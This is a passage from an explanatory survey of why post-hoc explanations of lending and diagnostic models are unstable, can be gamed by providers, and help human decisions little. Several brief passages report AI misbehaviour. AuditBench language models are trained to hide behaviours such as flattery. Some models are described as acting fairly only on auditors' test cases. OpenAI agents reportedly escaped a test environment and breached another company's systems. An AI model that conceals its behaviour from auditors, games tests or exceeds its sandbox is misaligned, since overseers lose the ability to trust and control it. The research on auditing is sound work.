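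Most cases are less extreme. With a neural network designed for tabular data, the same fact ranked first in about 96 percent of runs on German credit data. On Give Me Some Credit, a larger dataset of borrowers, the same fact ranked first in only 70 percent of runs, and when two runs were compared, their top-ranked facts differed 43 percent of the time. The scores changed little, but many were so close together that small changes altered their order.

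No theorem shows that this kind of disagreement is unavoidable. For a given model, applicant and population, each exact Shapley score has a single value, and estimates from larger samples get closer to it. Quadrupling the number of records roughly halves the random error but takes longer. With 100 records, computing explanations for 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each.

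Lenders could also fix the random numbers, which would make the explanation repeatable but no less arbitrary. They could instead replace the sample with a few typical records. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs but changed the result. For a decision tree on the larger credit dataset, the top three facts differed from those for the full population by more than the researchers' threshold in 89 percent of comparisons with typical records, compared with 6 percent with random samples.

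### A borrower midway between two options

A small change in an applicant's own facts can also change the explanation. Van Erven (2022), in *The Limits of Explainable Machine Learning*, imagines telling one applicant to raise their income from €35,000 to €40,000, and another to raise theirs from €35,001 to €45,000. Most people would expect two applicants this similar to get nearly the same advice.

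Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no explanation method can be both recourse sensitive and robust for every model. An explanation is recourse sensitive if it points in a direction that would get the applicant the desired result, whenever a change of at most a given size could do so. It doesn't have to say how far to go. An explanation is robust if it changes gradually, without jumps, as the applicant's facts change. For any limit on the size of the change, there is a model with a gradually changing score for which no method has both properties.

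Suppose a lender approves loans with a repayment period of up to two years or at least six years, and refuses anything in between. Applicants can change the period by at most three years. Someone who asks for two and a half years can get approval only by shortening the period, and someone who asks for five and a half only by lengthening it. Between three and five years, either change would work. Let a negative score mean "shorten" and a positive score mean "lengthen". The score must then be negative at two and a half years and positive at five and a half. If it changes gradually, it is zero somewhere between three and five years, and an applicant at that point gets no advice even though either change would work. The score can avoid zero only by jumping from negative to positive. If it jumps at four years, applicants who ask for a day less and a day more than four years get opposite advice.

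When a decision depends on several facts, a method could blend the two options to avoid the jump, but the blend can fail. A borrower with sufficient income might qualify by paying off £4,000 of debt or by staying in their job for two more years. Paying off £2,000 and staying for one year would meet neither condition.

Fokkema and colleagues also tested methods on a program that accepts profile pictures if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. When both are equally bright, making the background either lighter or darker would help. LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods gave every pixel the same score, but changing every pixel equally would not change the contrast.

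This theorem covers every method that gives one number per fact, including counterfactuals, since the changes they recommend are such numbers. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers only complete and linear scoring methods. Simple models can be exceptions. If the score is a weighted sum, or more generally if every case on a straight line between two approved cases is also approved, each refused applicant has exactly one nearest approved case, and it shifts gradually as the applicant's facts change. The repayment example lacks this guarantee because four years is refused while a shorter and a longer period are approved.

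Fokkema and colleagues argue that recourse should take priority over robustness. The jump does limited harm if both pieces of advice are correct. The nearest counterfactual also can't produce van Erven's income example. If €40,000 is enough for the first applicant, it is enough for the second, whose other facts are the same. The smallest change can jump in direction but not in size. Few people are exactly at the midpoint, but anyone close to it can find a similar applicant who received different advice.

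### Equally good models

Model multiplicity occurs when several models predict about equally well but differ in their rules or in individual decisions. Researchers also call it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It can give applicants grounds to challenge a decision and let lenders choose a simpler model, but it also makes the explanation depend on which model the lender happened to train.

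*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP rankings of factors between models that gave the same predictions. In 35.4 percent of 93,510 comparisons on 24 datasets, the rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Most of the disagreement was between different types of model, such as tree-based and linear ones. In one example, two models both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor is prior convictions in one and age in the other. The rankings can differ because SHAP also runs the models on artificial combinations of facts, where their outputs may differ.

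Retraining the same type of model can also change the explanation of a decision. Hwang and colleagues found that on small datasets, retraining generally changed explanations more than SHAP's random sampling did, while on large datasets, sampling changed them more.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that such conflicts can rule out any single ranking. Suppose a lender records each applicant's income twice, once from the tax return and once from bank statements. Model 1 adds 0.8 times the tax figure to 0.2 times the bank figure, and model 2 reverses the weights. Both approve totals of at least £30,000. An applicant with £28,000 on the tax return and £28,100 on the bank statements gets £28,020 from model 1 and £28,080 from model 2, so both refuse the application. But the tax return matters more than the bank statements in model 1, and less in model 2.

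The theorem concerns three properties of a ranking. A ranking is faithful to a model if it matches the order of that model's importance scores, stable if it is the same for all the models, and complete if it orders every pair of facts. A complete ranking has to put one of the two incomes first, and a stable ranking has to keep the same order for models 1 and 2. If the tax return comes first, the ranking is unfaithful to model 2, and if the bank statements come first, it is unfaithful to model 1.

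The theorem needs completeness only under a weaker definition of faithfulness than the one Caraker and colleagues use. They require a faithful ranking to reproduce every difference between a model's scores, so no ranking can be faithful to both models, even one that leaves some pairs undecided. Under the weaker definition, a faithful ranking must not contradict a model's scores but may report a tie where they differ. The same proof works for that definition.

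The proof assumes that for any two facts in a correlated group, some models rank the first higher and others the second. Correlation alone doesn't guarantee this, because every good model might rely more on the tax figure if it is much more reliable. Caraker and colleagues argue that opposite rankings are inevitable if the two facts are interchangeable in the data and a random training process treats them alike, but part of their argument is informal. These conditions fit two nearly identical income measures better than they fit another of their examples, income and the ratio of debt to income. A lender can avoid the problem by using a training process that always produces the same model, or by dropping one of the two measures.

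The researchers checked the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The central result assumes only that models with opposite rankings exist. The full collection of 305 theorems also uses 16 axioms, some of which describe how boosted trees choose between correlated facts. Lean verifies that the conclusions follow from these axioms, but not that real models satisfy them. At a correlation of 0.9, the axioms imply that boosted trees use the favored fact about 5.3 times as often as a near-duplicate, but in the researchers' experiments the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5.

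Caraker and colleagues found this instability in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. Under their theorem, a lender can still rank the facts in the one model it used, because the conflict arises only if the ranking must also hold for the other models.

### What the remedies give up

Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP scores over many models trained with different random numbers. In tests on artificial data, retraining a single model reversed the order of two correlated facts in 16 to 19 percent of comparisons. Averaging 25 models reduced this to between 3 and 4 percent. For one especially close pair in a breast cancer dataset, the rate was still about 30 percent with 25 models and fell to zero with 50.

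The average describes what such models tend to use, but the lender used only one of them to refuse the applicant. Suppose it was model 2, and the bank figure is too low because a month's pay is missing. An explanation of model 2 would direct the applicant to the bank figure, which the lender could correct. An average over both models would give the bank figure and the tax return figure about equal importance, even though the tax return is accurate.

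Reporting ties avoids arbitrary rankings but leaves some questions unanswered. In the same tests, one method ranked two facts only if the confidence intervals of their scores did not overlap. It reversed at most about 3 percent of its rankings but ranked only about 22 of the 40 pairs. Lenders could also add the scores of the two incomes and report a single score for "income". The combined weight is 1 in both models, so this score would hardly change between them, but the applicant would still not know which record to check.

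Two papers propose ways to reduce disagreement between explanation methods. *GRANITE* (2026) looks for groups of cases in which explanations agree. Among applicants with low debt, for example, the lending rule depends only on income, so explanations differ little. However, each explanation then applies only within its group. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead makes agreement between methods a goal of training. This changes the model to suit the methods, and two methods can agree even when both are misleading.

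The remaining option is to give several explanations. Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP repeatedly and reporting how much the results vary, which takes more computing time and gives the applicant a more complicated answer. Fokkema and colleagues suggest offering several possible changes. The borrower who wants a four-year loan would hear that either two years or six would be approved. Once the requested period passes three years, lengthening it becomes an option, but shortening it still works, so similar applicants no longer get contradictory advice.

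The provider may still report only harmless options, like the employer in the earlier hiring example. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) compared some 92,000 explanations from different methods and found high levels of disagreement. It also found that someone acting in bad faith could include or leave out particular facts. Requiring providers to report every explanation would prevent this, but the list can be very long. If an applicant could get a loan by improving any three of 20 facts, the provider would have to report 1,140 combinations.

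## Can an explanation be checked when its provider has an interest in it?

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as debugging or scientific research, where everyone involved wants the best possible explanation, from adversarial settings, where their interests conflict. An engineer who gets two conflicting explanations while debugging a model wants to find out why they differ. A lender who has refused an applicant gains from an explanation that leaves nothing to contest, because the applicant might use it to argue that the lender discriminated. If two explanations conflict, the lender can send the one that is less likely to be challenged.

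People often trust the reasons others give them, even when their interests differ. Bordt and colleagues argue that this trust depends on being able to test the reasons and on dealing with the same person repeatedly, so that someone who gives a false reason would suffer for it later. A refused applicant usually gets one letter and may never deal with the lender again.

### The nightclub bouncer

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare the lender to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin color. He can't admit this, so he tells a guest in white shoes that the club doesn't allow white shoes. She can check that her shoes are white and that such a rule would keep her out, but not whether he applies the rule to anyone else.

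In the formal version, some facts about a person are permitted grounds for a decision and others are forbidden. A decision function is legitimate if changing the forbidden facts never changes its decision. An applicant submits one application to a model on the provider's computer and receives a decision and an explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that the applicant can never tell from the decision and explanation whether the function is legitimate.

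For any decision, some legitimate function gives the applicant the same result, and the provider can explain that function instead of the one it used. Half of all legitimate yes-or-no functions give that result, because each function has an opposite that reverses all its decisions, and exactly one of the two matches the decision the applicant received. In the three-fact lending example, a lender that refused the borrower because of their ethnicity could present any of the 128 rules about income, debt and employment that would also refuse them.

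The result applies even if the lender's real model is simple enough to read, because an applicant who receives a readable rule can't tell whether the lender used it. It doesn't apply if the applicant has other information about the model, such as a rule the lender published beforehand. The proof doesn't show how often providers lie, but *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reviews research in which explanations concealed discriminatory rules.

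### Comparing several explanations

If the bouncer lets in another guest wearing white shoes, his explanation was false. Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an incoherent pair if they have the same permitted facts but receive different decisions. Such a pair exists exactly when the model's decisions depend on forbidden facts. Searching through all possible applicants would therefore always reveal whether they do, but with hundreds of facts the search would take far too long.

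Le Merrer and Trédan tested how often a shorter search would succeed. They trained 30 small neural networks on German credit data with 24 facts per person, and treated four of these facts as forbidden: employment, age, being a foreigner, and a combined entry for sex and marital status. For each of 50 people, they replaced the forbidden facts with those of each of the other 49. Replacing all four changed the decision in 4.25 percent of cases, and replacing only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27 percent.

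At these rates, someone would need to test 107 random pairs for a 99 percent chance of finding an incoherent one when all four facts vary, and about 1,700 when only sex and marital status do. (The paper gives 160 and 2,555, but these figures correspond to a 99.9 percent chance.) An organization that can submit test applications could do this unless the provider limits the number of queries, but a single applicant could not. Real applicants are also unlikely to form such pairs by chance, because two people would have to match on all 20 permitted facts.

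False reasons are easier to expose if they cover many people. If a lender claims to refuse everyone with insufficient income, one approved applicant with insufficient income refutes the claim. If the stated reason applies only to people with exactly the applicant's facts, there may be nobody to compare the applicant with.

### How many explanations does an audit need?

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how much data it takes to check explanations against one another. It defines a local explanation as a simple rule together with the region where the rule should hold. Anchors include an explicit region, while gradients and LIME imply a weighted sum that holds somewhere around the applicant. SHAP doesn't fit this definition because it specifies neither a rule nor a region.

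The auditor may be a regulator or a group of applicants who pool their letters. The auditor has the facts, decisions and explanations of n randomly chosen people, but no other access to the model. An explanation fails if its rule contradicts the model for more than a chosen share of the people in its region. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations fail.

The only evidence about an explanation comes from other people in its region. If the region contains a share λ of the population, the auditor can expect to find about nλ of them there, so the number of people needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor with enough data can always succeed. With too little data, every auditing method gives an inaccurate estimate at least a third of the time for some model and some set of explanations. If the tolerances are set at 0.01, their proof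 shows that this can happen for any n up to:

n = 1 / (2592 × λ^0.92)

A rule about income that covers half of all applicants is easy to check, since 200 letters provide about 100 test cases. Explanations of complicated models may have to cover far fewer people. In one example, d facts describe each applicant, the applicants lie on three concentric spheres, and the model treats those on the middle sphere differently from everyone else. For an applicant on the outer sphere, any explanation that uses a weighted sum within some distance of the applicant either is wrong about at least a sixth of the people in that region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population.

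| Number of facts | Largest possible share of the population in an accurate region | Explanations that may still be too few |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1.2 billion | 84,000 |
| 30 | 1 in 69 trillion | 2 billion |

With 20 facts, such a region would contain about seven of the people now alive, and with 30 it would probably contain only the applicant. (The last column is an illustration, because the formula comes from a proof about rules like anchors and the regions come from a result about weighted sums.)

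These are worst cases, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that auditors can check anchors for tables with few facts. The limit also applies only if the auditor has to wait for people who fall in the right region. An auditor who can run the model could instead estimate the share of errors from 1,000 realistic invented applicants, however small the region is. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't verify such explanations on their own and that auditors need more access to the model.

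### Choosing among accurate explanations

An audit that only looks for false explanations would miss a provider who chooses whichever true explanation suits it. Bordt and colleagues point out that the provider controls the explanation method, its settings, the exact model and, for methods such as SHAP, the population used for comparison. Different methods often disagree, as the previous section showed, but even a single method can leave plenty of choice. Using a common type of model on German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person.

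In the three-fact lending example, the SHAP scores for the applicant who fails all three conditions depend on the comparison population. If SHAP compares the applicant only with approved borrowers who have low debt and short employment, income and debt each score −1/2 and employment scores 0. If it compares the applicant only with approved borrowers who have high debt and long employment, income and employment each score −1/2 and debt scores 0. Both calculations are correct, so the lender can choose whether to name debt or employment alongside income as a main reason.

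A regulator could prescribe the explanation method, its settings and the population. Anyone with access to the model could easily check that the lender had complied, and the lender could not try several methods and report the most convenient result. But the lender would still choose the model, and equally accurate models can have different explanations for the same decision. On the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found that fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. A regulator would find it hard to argue that the lender should have used a different model that is no more accurate.

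Bordt and colleagues conclude that local post-hoc explanations are either trivial or harmful in adversarial settings. This is too strong for counterfactual explanations. If an applicant would get a loan by raising their income to £45,000, telling them so is useful even if the lender chose that advice from a hundred alternatives. A rule requiring the nearest counterfactual under a prescribed distance measure would also remove most of the lender's choice for a given model. The conclusion is more convincing when applicants want to contest a decision, because the lender can leave out whatever would support a complaint.

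### Can outside tests certify a fair procedure?

Bordt and colleagues recommend that an examiner who can run the model ignore the provider's explanations and test the model directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups. The applicant still needs a reason for the decision.

Popoola and Sheppard argue that inputs and outputs alone are not enough to certify that a procedure is fair. They call a procedure fair if people who are alike in all relevant ways get the same range of explanations regardless of their group. A lender could violate this while approving both groups equally often, for instance by weighing debt more heavily for one group and income more heavily for the other. They claim that any post-hoc method that only runs the model will produce the same explanations for some fair model and some unfair one. Their proof sketch describes a model that behaves fairly on the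 auditor's test cases and unfairly on real applicants.

This works only if the test cases differ from the real ones. An auditor who could run the deployed model on every possible application would see any difference in its decisions, so the sketch doesn't establish the permanent barrier that Popoola and Sheppard infer from it. But it applies to audits that cover a small fraction of possible cases, which is usually all auditors can manage.

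Their conclusion holds without exception under a stricter idea of fair procedure, in which a program must never consult ethnicity. Suppose one program approves everyone with sufficient income. Another looks up each applicant's ethnicity and runs a separate branch of code for each group, but every branch applies the same income test. The two programs give the same answer to every application, so no outside test can distinguish them. Someone has to read the code to find out whether a program consults ethnicity.

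Companies have also recognized tests and changed their behavior in response. Kayser-Bril (2019), in *“Explainable AI” doesn’t work for online services*, recalls that Volkswagen programmed cars to behave differently during pollution tests. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta, the owner of Facebook, tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted the results.

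### Giving auditors more access

Le Merrer and Trédan told Kayser-Bril that auditing a model should resemble a restaurant inspection, where inspectors go into the kitchen instead of judging hygiene by the dishes. *Access Denied* (2025) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only run the model. White-box access also includes the model's internal numbers, and grey-box access lies in between. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents and internal evaluations.

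Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much access to a model helps an auditor. They trained small classifiers and trained other networks to audit them, varying the level of access, the number of queries and the size of the auditing network. For estimating the difference in average predictions between two groups, more queries and a larger auditing network helped more than deeper access. Access was decisive when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real response or its response to a different input, and the early layers of the network were the most informative. A regulator who trusts the answers may therefore need only the right to ask many questions, while one who suspects false answers needs access to the model's internals.

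Companies resist such access because it can expose trade secrets and personal data. Goyal and colleagues describe how limited access can be even after a serious incident. OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, which took six days. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

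Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner with full access may also need considerable staff to retrain and test a system that a large team built. Even then, the examiner can establish whether the provider ran its explanation method properly, but cannot show that this method was the only correct choice.

Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that adds little computation by comparison. The provider has to answer a large set of cases without learning which answers the auditor will read. Hiding unfairness then requires many more false answers, and an auditor who already knows some of the true answers is more likely to notice them. The protocol tests for differences between groups but does not verify the reason for an individual refusal.

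### Proving where an explanation came from

Cryptographers have developed zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove a statement about secret information without revealing that information. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) uses the example of a benefit that depends on income, where the citizen's income stays confidential.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies this technique to LIME. The lender first publishes a commitment, a string of characters that binds it to one set of model weights without revealing them. With each decision, it sends a LIME explanation and a proof that it computed the explanation from the committed model by the agreed procedure. The applicant and the lender each contribute a random number used to select the altered cases, so neither can control the selection.

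The lender could no longer invent a new rule for each applicant, as the bouncer does for each guest, because every explanation has to come from the model that makes the decisions. This works only if the lender commits to a model before it sees the applications and every applicant checks against the same commitment. Other methods depend on a similar condition. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), which uses the model owner's help to make audits more efficient, does not cover owners who can change the model after learning the audit cases.

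In tests on credit and census data, the lender's side took up to about a minute and a half to produce a proof, and the applicant's side took 0.12 seconds to check it. The neural networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 16 units each and roughly 600 adjustable numbers, and the explanations used 300 altered cases. These times don't show that the method is practical for large models.

The proof guarantees that the lender ran LIME correctly, but LIME's weights can still mislead an applicant who doesn't know how far they apply. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that the proof offers no protection if the lender trained the model itself to produce harmless-looking explanations. Ruling this out would require a further proof about the training.

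Lenders could use the same technique to prove counterfactuals, which should take less computation than LIME. A single run of the committed model on the changed application shows that it would have been approved, whereas LIME needs hundreds of runs. Yadav and colleagues cite a classic theorem that zero-knowledge proofs exist for every problem in NP. The theorem is less helpful for proving that no smaller change would have worked. For neural networks, that problem is generally in coNP, where only a "no" answer is known to be easy to confirm. A lender may therefore be able to prove that its advice works but not that it is the least demanding advice.

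## Do explanations help people in controlled tests?

An honest lender can compute an explanation exactly as a regulator prescribes and still teach the reader nothing. The theorems on uninformative explanations concern what a perfect reasoner could rule out, so only experiments can show whether loan officers, doctors or engineers do better with an explanation than without one. Because real models rarely come with a known correct explanation, some researchers create test cases by scrambling a model or planting a fault in it.

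### Scrambled models

Explanations of image classifiers are often heat maps, called saliency maps, that highlight the pixels with the largest feature scores. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what the network has learned. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. In the other, they trained the network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorize. A map that reflects what the network learned should change substantially in both tests.

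The plain gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which computes gradients for the network's last layer of image features instead of for single pixels. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map when the weights were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using the network. Integrated Gradients was harder to judge because the outline of a bird stayed visible after several parts of the network had become random, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the original.

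*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test on images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. A failure therefore shows only that a method's maps didn't depend on the network's weights for the kind of image tested. Passing also proves little, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong.

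More recent versions of the test cover language models. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each active on only a small share of text. Another language model then describes each feature in words, and a score measures how well the description predicts where the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that these scores were often similar for trained models and for copies with random weights. The descriptions of the random copies may be true, since even a random network reacts consistently to particular words, so a high score doesn't show that the autoencoder has found something the model learned.

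Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the tool instead of the model. Autoencoders with some parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The researchers also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, three of the four autoencoder designs tested recovered 7 to 9 percent of these features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent.

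### Planted faults

If researchers plant a fault, they know what an explanation should reveal. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a classifier on pictures of birds against a sky and dogs in front of a bamboo forest. It learned the backgrounds so well that it gave the label matching the background for 97 percent of pictures with no animal in them. The heat maps correctly highlighted the background. But when the researchers mislabeled 10 percent of the training images, the heat maps for those images looked much the same as they did with correct labels.

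The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. A model that relied on image backgrounds got median ratings of 2 or 3, depending on the type of heat map, while a sound model got 3 or 4. A model trained on wrong labels got medians of only 1 or 2, but participants mainly judged it by its predictions rather than the heat maps.

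An engineer often doesn't know what fault to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and a network learned to recognize this age group by the tag. The heat maps highlighted the tag on X-rays that had it but gave no clear sign of a problem on X-rays without it, so an engineer who didn't suspect the tag might never examine the right image. The maps also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag when the network ignored it. When the network relied on a blurred background instead, the maps did not reliably reveal this even to someone who knew about the blur.

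In the same study, 200 participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. About half had trained a model before, and some received a warning about possible faults. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of concepts chosen by the user | 4 | 3 | 2 |
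| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All three explanations made people more cautious about the faulty model, but lowered its rating only to 3, the middle of the scale. The training images lowered the sound model's rating just as much. Participants rejected the faulty model only when they had both a warning and the concept explanation.

Newer methods have done well when researchers knew which fault they had planted. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a test that put a colored patch on a growing share of dog pictures. As the classifier came to rely on the patch, the method increasingly pointed to it. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varied the availability of a shortcut in eleven steps and scored the importance of real concepts in the pictures. These scores fell as the model relied more on the shortcut, with a correlation of 0.85 on one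 dataset and 0.82 on another. Neither test measured whether someone who did not know about the shortcut would have found it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did test for unknown faults. The researchers trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, and to avoid disclosing it. An AI agent questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and made ten guesses about the behavior. With questions alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which generated many varied prompts and collected the model's responses, raised this to 58 percent. Tools that examined or altered the model's internal activity helped with some of the easier models, but sparse autoencoders helped little with any of them. Even when a tool produced relevant evidence, the agent sometimes failed to use that evidence, separate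 it from noise or turn it into a hypothesis.

Success with planted faults may not carry over to natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviors that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Another AI model then predicted whether edits like this would change a behavior. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviors, but here they did not improve the predictions beyond what the predicting model could infer from the conversation alone. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behavior, but when the researchers checked one tool's output for a statement that the first led to the second,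 they almost never found it.

### Understanding a model and correcting it

Studies with human participants measure whether people like or trust an explanation, predict what the model will do, notice its errors, or make better decisions. An explanation can improve some of these outcomes and worsen others. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured most of them separately in four experiments with 3,800 lay participants. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, and most of these people had a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about the apartment, while others saw only its predictions. The model's predictions were the same for everyone on all but one of the test apartments.

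People who saw the two-fact formula predicted the model's output much better than the other groups did. The reported test statistics imply an advantage of roughly 0.9 standard deviations. But they did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula overpriced it by adding $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations, and about 0.3 when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices. The difference essentially disappeared in a later experiment when the researchers pointed out unusual apartments, which suggests that the formula had distracted people from the odd floor plan.

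On a five-point scale, participants in the first experiment also reported a quarter of a point more confidence in the two-fact formula than in the eight-fact model whose workings they could not see, but they followed both equally closely. Ratings of trust can therefore be a poor guide to behavior, yet medical studies often use them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 118 non-experts rated counterfactual images above LIME and another type of heat map for understanding, trust and satisfaction. These ratings do not show whether the images would help a doctor diagnose a patient.

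### Decisions with and without explanations

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) observed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in nearly all earlier studies where explanations had improved decisions, the AI alone did better than people did, even with its help. When detecting fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 51 percent of the time on their own and 75 percent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would have raised their accuracy.

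Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve results compared with showing only the AI's confidence. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

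A study that tests explanations only with correct AI advice can't measure any harm they do when the advice is wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 80 percent of cases, and explanations raise people's accuracy by 2 percentage points in those cases but lower it by 8 points in the rest. The overall effect is zero, because 0.8 × 2 equals 0.2 × 8, but the study would report a gain of 2 points. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice and acknowledges this limitation.

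A randomized trial among hospital clinicians tested explanations with bad advice as well. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. The participants judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Two cases came without AI, as a baseline. When participants saw the AI's predictions, 226 also received image-based explanations and 231 did not.

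When participants saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations, their accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline. That gain includes the benefit of the predictions, so it doesn't measure the effect of the explanations alone. With a systematically biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reduce the loss. The participants were hospital clinicians, so inexperience with the task can't account for this.

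*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies involved classification tasks with right and wrong answers. The effects below are in standard deviations of accuracy.

| Comparison | Average effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations vs. no help | 0.52 | Yes |
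| AI with explanations vs. AI alone | 0.09 | Yes |
| – studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | No |
| – studies with some risk of bias | 0.11 | Yes |
| – studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | Yes |
| – feature scores | 0.11 | Yes |
| – similar examples | 0.07 | No |
| – counterfactuals | −0.02 | No |

If accuracy follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 moves an average participant to about the 70th percentile of people without help. An effect of 0.09 moves an average participant with AI advice to about the 54th percentile of people who get the same advice without explanations. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the prediction. The three types of explanation did not differ significantly, so the table is weak evidence for preferring feature scores to counterfactuals.

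One study in the medical imaging review found a similar pattern among 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant. Cau and Spano compared explanations of single decisions with explanations of the whole model in experiments on loan approval and job candidate screening. In both tasks, the AI's confidence was the strongest predictor of accuracy and over-reliance.

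Language models can now write fluent explanations, which may make the problem worse. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), such explanations did not meaningfully improve people's accuracy or help them judge how sure they should be. Their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on correct ones, and they took longer to decide.

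*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations made people more likely to follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. The share of decisions in which they did so rose by 2.1 percentage points when the AI combined all types of data into one recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type. The explanations did not measurably reduce people's willingness to overrule wrong advice.

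### When an explanation makes checking easier

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) offers a simple theory of these mixed results. An explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and for most tasks no type of explanation makes verification easy. A heat map over a lung may show where the network found evidence of pneumonia, but the doctor still has to decide whether the patient has it.

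*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) tested the related idea that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. If, for example, a correct answer earns a participant $1 and the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, checking is worth at most 10 cents on average, even if it catches and corrects every error. A participant who values the effort at 20 cents will therefore accept the AI's answer without checking it. An explanation that reduces the effort to 5 cents makes checking worthwhile, but one as hard to follow as the maze itself does not. In the experiments, over-reliance did depend on the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the payment for correct answers.

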